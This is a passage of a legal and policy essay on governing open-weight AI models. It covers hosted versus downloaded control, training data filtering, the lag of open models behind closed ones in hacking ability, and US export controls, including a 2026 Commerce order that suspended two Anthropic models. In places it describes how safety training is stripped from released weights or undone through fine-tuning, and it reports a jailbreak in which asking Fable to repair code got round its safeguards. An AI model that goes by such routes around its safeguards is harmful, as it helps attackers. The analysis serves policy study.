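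Getting permission is the harder problem. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so Meta would have had little reason to host an experiment that might find a copyrighted novel in its model. Cooper and colleagues didn't need Meta's permission because they could download the weights. A law could require companies to admit independent researchers, or a public body could run the sandbox, but somebody would still decide which projects to accept. With downloaded weights, other people can repeat an experiment even after the provider changes or withdraws the model, but with hosted access they would need the host to keep old models available.

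Most of the published work described here used models well behind the best. Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a tiny model, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous models would therefore leave much of this research unaffected. It would interfere more with safety research on the restricted models, since results from small models may not hold for them. A well-run sandbox could make up for much of that loss, but it probably wouldn't give researchers the freedom to investigate something the host would rather they didn't.

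### Informative things that can still be regulated

If interpretability succeeded completely and engineers could read weights as easily as they read a computer program, that would help a developer get past the first stage of Krause's test. But weights would then only have the same status as source code, which a government can still restrict because of what the code does, as in *Corley*.

Physical objects can also be both informative and dangerous. A virologist can learn a great deal from a frozen sample of bird flu by reading its genes. The government may still control who receives the sample, because the virus can infect people whether or not anybody studies it.

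Evidence about what people can learn from weights matters more for how a government regulates them than for whether it may regulate them. Under intermediate scrutiny, a ban that ended useful research would be harder to defend than one that gave researchers another way to do it. The more people can learn from weights, the stronger the case for giving researchers that alternative.

Better interpretability could also make releasing a model's weights more dangerous. Someone who could edit a large model by hand, as Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small one, might try to remove the part that makes it refuse to help with an attack.

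## Whether use can be governed after the weights are released

A ban on misuse does little unless somebody can notice the misuse and either stop it or catch the person responsible. The provider of a hosted model can often do this. The developer can't once people have downloaded the weights, so governments have to depend on safeguards built into the weights and on whatever the user still needs from someone else.

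### What a developer gives up

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider sees requests and can look for patterns of abuse | Only the person running the copy sees them |
| Filters | The provider screens questions and answers | The person running the copy can leave the filters out |
| Limits on access | The provider can check identities, cap usage and close accounts | Anyone with a copy can run it as much as their hardware allows |
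| Updates | A fix reaches every customer at once | A fix reaches only people who install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |
| Trained refusals | They stay unless the provider changes them | They stay until somebody trains them out |

The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows how much control a provider has. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order was crude, but it took effect. A similar order would not have disabled copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

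Providers don't fully control hosted models either. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes undo a model's safety training through the provider's fine-tuning service, and that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. But a provider that discovers either problem can respond. A flaw in an open model is also in every product that other companies have built on that model, and each company has to decide whether to fix it.

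Few people have the skill and computing power to remove safeguards from the largest open models, but a professional team can do it and post the result for everyone else. Volunteers saved other people work in the same way when they scanned PGP's printed source code in 1997.

### Testing for the worst user

Before releasing a model, a careful developer has to find out what a determined attacker could turn it into. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, the open-weight release it had delayed on safety grounds. OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and their colleagues trained the model further to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and at hacking, let it browse the web for the biology tasks, and compared the result with other models.

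The altered version of gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, the altered version might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert.

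The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI could supervise people's use of o3, while nobody supervises a private copy of gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models is fairer, since DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released models that did about as well, but it shows only that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond what those models already posed.

Training a model to be as harmful as possible and then testing it is much more informative than questioning the version that refuses harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues want every developer of a frontier open-weight model to do it. But Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

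### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers add most safeguards after the main training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. They have tried to make models "unlearn" it, but Tse and colleagues report that this tends to hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

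A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how well this works in an August 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used software to remove text about dangerous biology from some models' training data. Then they tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over up to 10,000 training steps.

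Safeguards that developers add after training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those the researchers tried, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

This is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who want open models to be safe, but the models were tiny by current standards. The researchers also measured knowledge with test questions, which is not the same as measuring whether a person could do harm. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities.

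Results from one field may not carry over to another. Outsiders partly undid the effects of filtering the training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, by fine-tuning it. Hacking knowledge may be even harder to filter out, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack it.

Filtering training data restricts knowledge rather than use, and developers do it because nobody will be able to restrict what people do with the model after its release. People can still read every text, so filtering limits freedom much less than censoring the texts would. But a law that required filtering would override developers' decisions about which texts to leave out of their training data, an editorial choice that Paradis thinks the First Amendment protects.

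### How far open models trail closed ones

Filtering is voluntary, and some developers won't do it. A government deciding how much to worry about those developers needs to know how soon an open model will match today's best closed model.

Open models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each leading open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

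It isn't clear that this lag is shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Comparisons over several years are also shaky. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all past models by one set of tests, because every test reflects the time when it was made.

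Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

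The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks that have no active defenders. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the higher figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It adds that when a model gets stuck, the results don't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

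The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, a few weeks later, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In a test based on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block any of this activity in either test.

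The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 was better at general tasks than at hacking. If Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, as the White House alleges, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block answers about it. Filters on a hosted model might therefore have limited what an open model learned. This is speculation, but it fits the results.

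In October the research group Epoch AI put the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This is a reason to doubt that the lag is steadily shrinking, though it doesn't show the lag has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. AISI warns that its own figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

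### What a few months allow

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly they work:

time to spare = lag − (time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it)

Suppose a closed model makes it possible to find a serious flaw in hospital software. In this invented example, defenders take a month to find it, the supplier takes another month to fix it, and hospitals take four months to install the fix. With a lag of ten months they finish four months early. With a lag of five months, criminals using an open model have a month to attack the hospitals that are still waiting:

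5 − (1 + 1 + 4) = −1

Installing security fixes sooner would help as much as delaying the open model's release. In November 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Mozilla's programmers had already fixed the flaws, but the fixes hadn't reached users.

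A developer can also give defenders more time to prepare. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let approved security partners test the model, then offered wider access, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, rightly present this as a good example. But the Firefox test shows that the model still had the dangerous ability when anyone could download it, so defenders have to use the extra time that a staged release gives them.

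A short lag means that a rule covering only a country's own developers may delay very little. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Congress had banned releases like Ergo last month, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would matter more if an American company wanted to release a model as good as the best closed ones, because no Chinese equivalent would exist yet.

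A short lag also leaves regulators little time. A review that takes two months uses up most of a three-month lag, and a law that takes two years to pass will come into force long after open models have overtaken the closed models that prompted it. Rules made in advance for any model that reaches a given ability suit this pace better than rules about particular models.

### Computers, clouds and download sites

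Governments can still act on the things people need in order to use a downloaded model. Khawam argues that export controls can work even after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

To use released weights, people first need hardware. A file with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Most of the world's large AI computers are in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone there, and about 10% to China. Controls on advanced chips, including the American rule of November 2026, make it harder for foreign developers to train new models. They do much less to stop people from running a model already released, because running a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

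The need for expensive hardware won't stop many attackers, because they can pay a company to run the model for them. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with the older closed models that they match. The hardware requirement does, however, mean that most users of the largest models rely on such a company.

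How much a hosting company can see depends on the service it sells. A company that runs an open model and sells access to it receives every prompt, and could filter and monitor use almost as well as the original developer. A cloud company that only rents out computers knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not what the chips are doing unless it inspects its customers' data. Many customers chose an open model so that nobody would inspect their data. They can also switch to another host, including one that advertises that it keeps no records, because any company with the hardware can run an open model.

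American lawmakers have shown interest in cloud companies mainly because of China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing support in Congress for restricting remote access to advanced chips, which foreign customers can rent when they aren't allowed to buy them. An earlier proposal to make cloud companies report some of their foreign customers never took effect. Checking customers' identities would help investigators trace attacks more than it would help prevent them, since a customer with a stolen credit card looks much like any other.

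People usually download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. A site could ask for identification before letting anyone download the most capable models, and take down versions with their safeguards removed. Researchers are developing ways to tell which original a modified model came from, which would help sites find these versions.

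This would make dangerous versions harder to find by accident and might stop casual misuse, but a determined person could still get a copy privately, as people did with the first LLaMA model in 2023. Even the existing restrictions on use are often missing from the new version when somebody modifies a model and posts it again on these sites.

### Businesses and the final act

Businesses that build products on open models are much easier to regulate than private users. They have addresses, bank accounts and reputations, and a regulator can require them to add filters, keep logs and install updates. MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but notes that even the ordinary use of AI models carries significant and foreseeable risks. Regulating the business is probably enough to deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a program that screens job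 applicants unfairly, whether the model is open or closed.

Regulating businesses that use open-weight models does not help against people who want to do harm and have no business to regulate. The last chance to stop them is when they attempt the harm, and that chance is much better with biological weapons, which still take laboratory work, than with hacking. Tse and colleagues suggest requiring companies that make DNA to check every order, which would work whatever model the customer used, or if they used none. Against hackers, the best remaining defence is to have fewer weaknesses, so AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to strengthen basic security.

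Regulating use rather than knowledge is therefore easier in biology than in computer security. A government that does not restrict model weights can still police several later steps in biology, but in computer security it relies on millions of organisations to install their updates.

### Sanctions and liability for hosts

The Trump administration has considered using several of these points against Chinese open models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that copy American models through covert, large-scale distillation. Americans need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Entity List. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that listing a Chinese AI company would effectively cut off American access to its models.

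That may be true of businesses, whose lawyers would tell them to stay away. But the list mainly governs what Americans send to a company, so listing Moonshot would more certainly hurt its chip supply than stop anyone from downloading a file it has already published. Bessent's reason for acting also would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained an equally dangerous model without copying anyone.

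The other main idea is to make hosting companies liable. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. The idea was reportedly still under consideration in early September 2026, along with Entity List designations (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026).

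It is reasonable to hold hosts responsible for what they can control, such as securing their servers, watching for abuse and testing models for hidden flaws. But no host can guarantee that a model with a trillion weights has no hidden flaws, so the order as Axios describes it would have worked more like a ban. It would also have affected companies that keep customers' data in the United States and can see what their customers are doing. Users who gave up on those companies could download the model or use a host abroad.

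It is doubtful that the United States could ban the files themselves. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Sharma and Jennifer Tridgell ask whether a ban on open weights could be implemented at all. Sharma had written in September that a true ban on downloads might be unlawful, and she says this is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, a defence law passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A government is free to choose its own software, and such rules are easy to enforce, but they have almost no effect on misuse by anyone else.

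Axios reported in August that the administration's voluntary safety framework expressly states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

### Where restricted users go

Opponents argue that these restrictions push people towards models with less supervision. Lawfare gives an example from June 2026, when Z.AI released a downloadable model the day after the order against Fable 5 and promoted it as available without borders. An article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China but would spread Chinese models.

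The June example is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Z.AI must have trained its model long before the order, so the order can't have caused the release, though it gave the company excellent publicity. To show displacement, somebody would have to count how many of Anthropic's customers moved to Z.AI's model and stayed there after Fable came back on 1 July.

The argument is strongest against restrictions on hosted models. A customer who loses access to Fable and downloads GLM-5.2 goes from a service with filters and logs to a private copy with neither. If a government blocks an American open model, the customer only moves from one unsupervised model to another. The Chinese model may have weaker safeguards, but people can remove the safeguards from either one.

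The effect of a restriction also depends on which users can switch to another model. A startup that can't get an American model will readily use a slightly worse Chinese one, but an attacker who needs a particular ability may find that no substitute has it yet. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at everyday work but far behind them at breaking into software. A restriction in July on an equally open American model with top hacking skills would therefore have kept those skills from attackers for some months, even if every legitimate user had switched to Kimi.

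China may not keep supplying substitutes, either. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. If it adopted them, the claim that someone else will always release an equivalent would be much weaker, and an American restriction would achieve more than it does now.

Hedlin would rather compete with Chinese open models than restrict them. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety, and to buy such models for its own use. He also suggests that the leading closed-model companies sell American developers the right to train on their models' answers. If filtering really doesn't reduce ordinary performance, most users would have no reason to avoid a filtered model, and the safer model could become the usual choice, though people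 looking for the missing knowledge would still download a different one.

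## Where United States export control has drawn the line

American export law has named model weights only once. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not to post weights for anyone to download. Commerce never enforced it. In June 2026 the department used other powers to restrict access rather than the export of weights, stopping foreigners from using two hosted models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers.

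### A licence for closed weights only

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added entry 4E091 to the bureau's control list. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the training data did not.

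BIS explained how to count. In a simple network, each weight needs about two operations per piece of training data to run the network forwards and four more to work out the adjustment. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, that gives:

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Exporters needed a licence for every country, though BIS made an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. American developers could still let foreign staff work on the weights, because BIS exempted most employees from the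 "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

BIS chose to control weights because a model is useless without them and the other components are often public or easy to reconstruct. Anyone holding the weights can also remove the safeguards more easily. BIS argued that terrorists who obtained one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make serious attacks much easier. BIS admitted that computation was only a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures.

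The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for exempting open weights. No open-weight model was known to have been trained with enough computation to fall under the control, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. BIS thought the benefits of open release exceeded the risks "for now", and gave as examples of who benefits small groups that study AI safety, small companies that build translation software, and governments that want to test models for themselves. The exemption also followed its general practice of not controlling published technology and software. BIS promised to keep watching for new risks.

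BIS left hosted access unrestricted for a different reason. It wanted the rest of the world to benefit from the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. In January 2025, it regarded selling access through an API as the safe alternative to exporting the weights.

### One model kept private, then posted

The threshold was not fixed at 10²⁶. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published training methods. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. In practice the threshold was:

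threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations needed to match the best published model

Suppose company A has a private model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, company B has one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, and all the published models are much weaker. Both companies need a licence to send their weights to a firm in Brazil, and officials will probably refuse.

Company A then posts its weights online. They are now published, so they leave export control altogether. The Brazilian firm can download them, and so can a military laboratory in China. What happens to company B depends on how many operations it would take to match A's model, which may differ from the number A actually used:

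| Operations needed to match A's model | Why | Does B still need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | A trained its model inefficiently | Yes, because 2 is more than 1.5 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | A used the best published methods | No |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | A used better methods that it kept secret | No |

B's file hasn't changed in any of these cases. Later improvements in training methods would not lower the threshold again, because BIS wanted exporters to have some certainty.

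Posting A's model would also let a company train it further, keep the result private and export that result without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. With the threshold at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10²⁵.

Distillation made it harder to count the operations used to train a model. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished material generated by another model, the developer had to include the operations that produced the material. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model. Distilling a closed model could therefore push a small model over the threshold, while distilling an open one added much less.

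This rule applies the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness, because each release loosens the rule for everyone else. The best published model could come from any country, so a Chinese developer could exempt American companies' private models from the rule by releasing a stronger one.

The rule also meant that Commerce might refuse to let company A send the weights to one Brazilian customer, yet would let it publish them for the whole world. This odd result made some sense because few companies want to give away such an expensive model. BIS was in effect relying on developers' commercial interests to keep the most dangerous weights private. Under the rule, it could not have stopped a developer that wanted to publish its best model.

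### A repeal announced in 2025 and completed in 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called ill-conceived and counterproductive, and told its staff not to enforce it.

Commerce's announcement did not end the rule, though lawyers have often written as if it did. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had published two versions of the announcement, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO therefore concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect. It also decided that a blanket policy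 of non-enforcement is itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

Commerce tried to remove entry 4E091 in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce acted against Anthropic that June.

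BIS formally made the repeal on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. That left the control list with no entry written for model weights, open or closed. The rule took effect immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Most of the November rule concerns chips. American law already restricted shipping advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. McQue (2026) describes this loophole in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The government's stated aim is to bring the limits on remote access into line with those on physical shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence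 Technology*, 2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That is about 2,500 chips at 4,800 units each, the threshold for the strictest chip controls, or fewer if the chips are more powerful. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

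Commerce applies this licence requirement to supplying the chip, with remote access as the forbidden end use. That is easier to defend legally than calling the access itself an export, because the chip is a physical object that someone sends abroad. Morrison Foerster still describes some of Commerce's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals as contestable.

### Eighteen days without Fable

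At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including to any foreign person anywhere. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it began shutting both models down for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

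Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter became public four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

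- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Section 744.22 fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick restricted every foreign person, which would include a Canadian accountant using Fable for spreadsheets. Lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented.

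Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the use of the other provision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked for the test results, and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

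Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and future releases. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he dropped it for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him saying a licence was "no longer required".

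### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic agreed that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

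Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller, a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It added that no safeguard can stop every jailbreak, so a standard this strict would stop every company from releasing new models.

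The public evidence doesn't settle this. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the flaw, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. An innocent-sounding request to repair code can produce an answer that helps an attacker. But the government never published its tests, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If those models could do the same things, restricting Fable alone would have made little difference to an attacker.

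The quick reversal fits either account. Anthropic may have fixed a real problem, since Fable returned with tighter limits on cybersecurity questions, or the administration may have used the order to gain influence over future releases. On 26 June another developer announced that it was giving its new models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. No law required this, but the developer had just seen what the government could do to a company that refused.

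Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. The law gave officials hardly any standards to apply, the same fault that Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules of the 1990s.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the startup that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right" to use the model. The order would have shut out Legion's employees in Canada even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency statutes. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would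 seek an injunction against enforcement.

A week later Commerce lifted the order, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules also lost its force once officials gave way on the points that affected him most. Officials can withdraw an order before a judge rules on it and issue another later, and a company that needs its models back quickly has little reason to insist on a ruling.

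Commerce never set out a full legal argument either, so lawyers have had to reconstruct one. Commerce could claim it was controlling Anthropic's weights, people's access to the running models, or the models' answers.

### Weights as technology

Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best. The Export Administration Regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who handle the files. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the researchers best able to fix the jailbreak.

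The definition also requires the information to be needed for another controlled item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify one. Mayer Brown adds that the word "models" appears in the EAR's definition of technology, but has been there since at least 1996, before anyone had this kind of model in mind. Commerce avoided this problem in the Diffusion Rule by giving weights their own entry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its entry for model weights in the technology category, which means it classified weights as a kind of information. Yet according to a note elsewhere on the same control list, the government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". BIS's reasons for controlling weights were just as functional, since it worried about what people could do with a stolen model, not what they could learn by reading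 it. Classifying weights as information could be awkward for the government in a free-speech case, although the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files suggests that the classification wouldn't decide the case.

Treating weights as ordinary software would create a different problem, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code. If weights are closer to object code, as Rozenshtein argued in 2024 for First Amendment purposes, an engineer from India could work on them in San Francisco without that counting as an export. Export law and constitutional law don't have to classify weights the same way, but a government lawyer would need to explain the difference.

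### Access as an export

Commerce apparently needed a broader theory, because its order covered everyone who used the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a foreign user's prompt exports the model. Under the deemed-export rule, an export occurs only if a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that a merely theoretical chance to access technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture, or source code.

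Commerce had also told companies for years that cloud services are generally outside export control. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code behind it. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce took the opposite position with Anthropic.

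The government's best reply is probably that distillation could eventually transfer part of the technology to users. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. But with enough effort, people can also reconstruct source code from object code, as the Harvard essay points out, and the EAR still don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The argument would also justify only a much narrower restriction than the one Commerce imposed. An accountant who asks Fable ten questions a day isn't copying it, so a limit on bulk use would have dealt with the risk.

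Congress seems to have doubted that the existing law covers remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill was still pending that summer. Opponents of the order reasonably ask why Congress would need to grant a power that Commerce already had. But the bill is weak evidence of what the earlier law means, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. The long-standing opinions and the wording of the release rule are stronger evidence against Commerce.

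If the bill became law, it would remove much of the doubt about hosted models, but only for models that Commerce had already made controlled items. It would not affect downloaded weights, because a person running a model on their own computer isn't using it remotely.

### Answers as controlled information

The government has a better argument for controlling some of the models' answers. An engineer who emails controlled missile designs to a foreign customer has exported them, whether a person or a machine produced them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that existing law clearly covers such answers. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which put simple questions about several categories of weapons to models from four leading American developers. All the models produced information in at least one category that an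 expert thought the State Department's arms-export rules would probably control. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests show that the legal problem exists but don't show whether the answers would help a weapons designer.

Published information is exempt from export control, and many of a model's answers only repeat what is already on the internet. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, much as the government feared Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb would do. Sending an answer to one customer does not publish it, even if the model is open to everyone.

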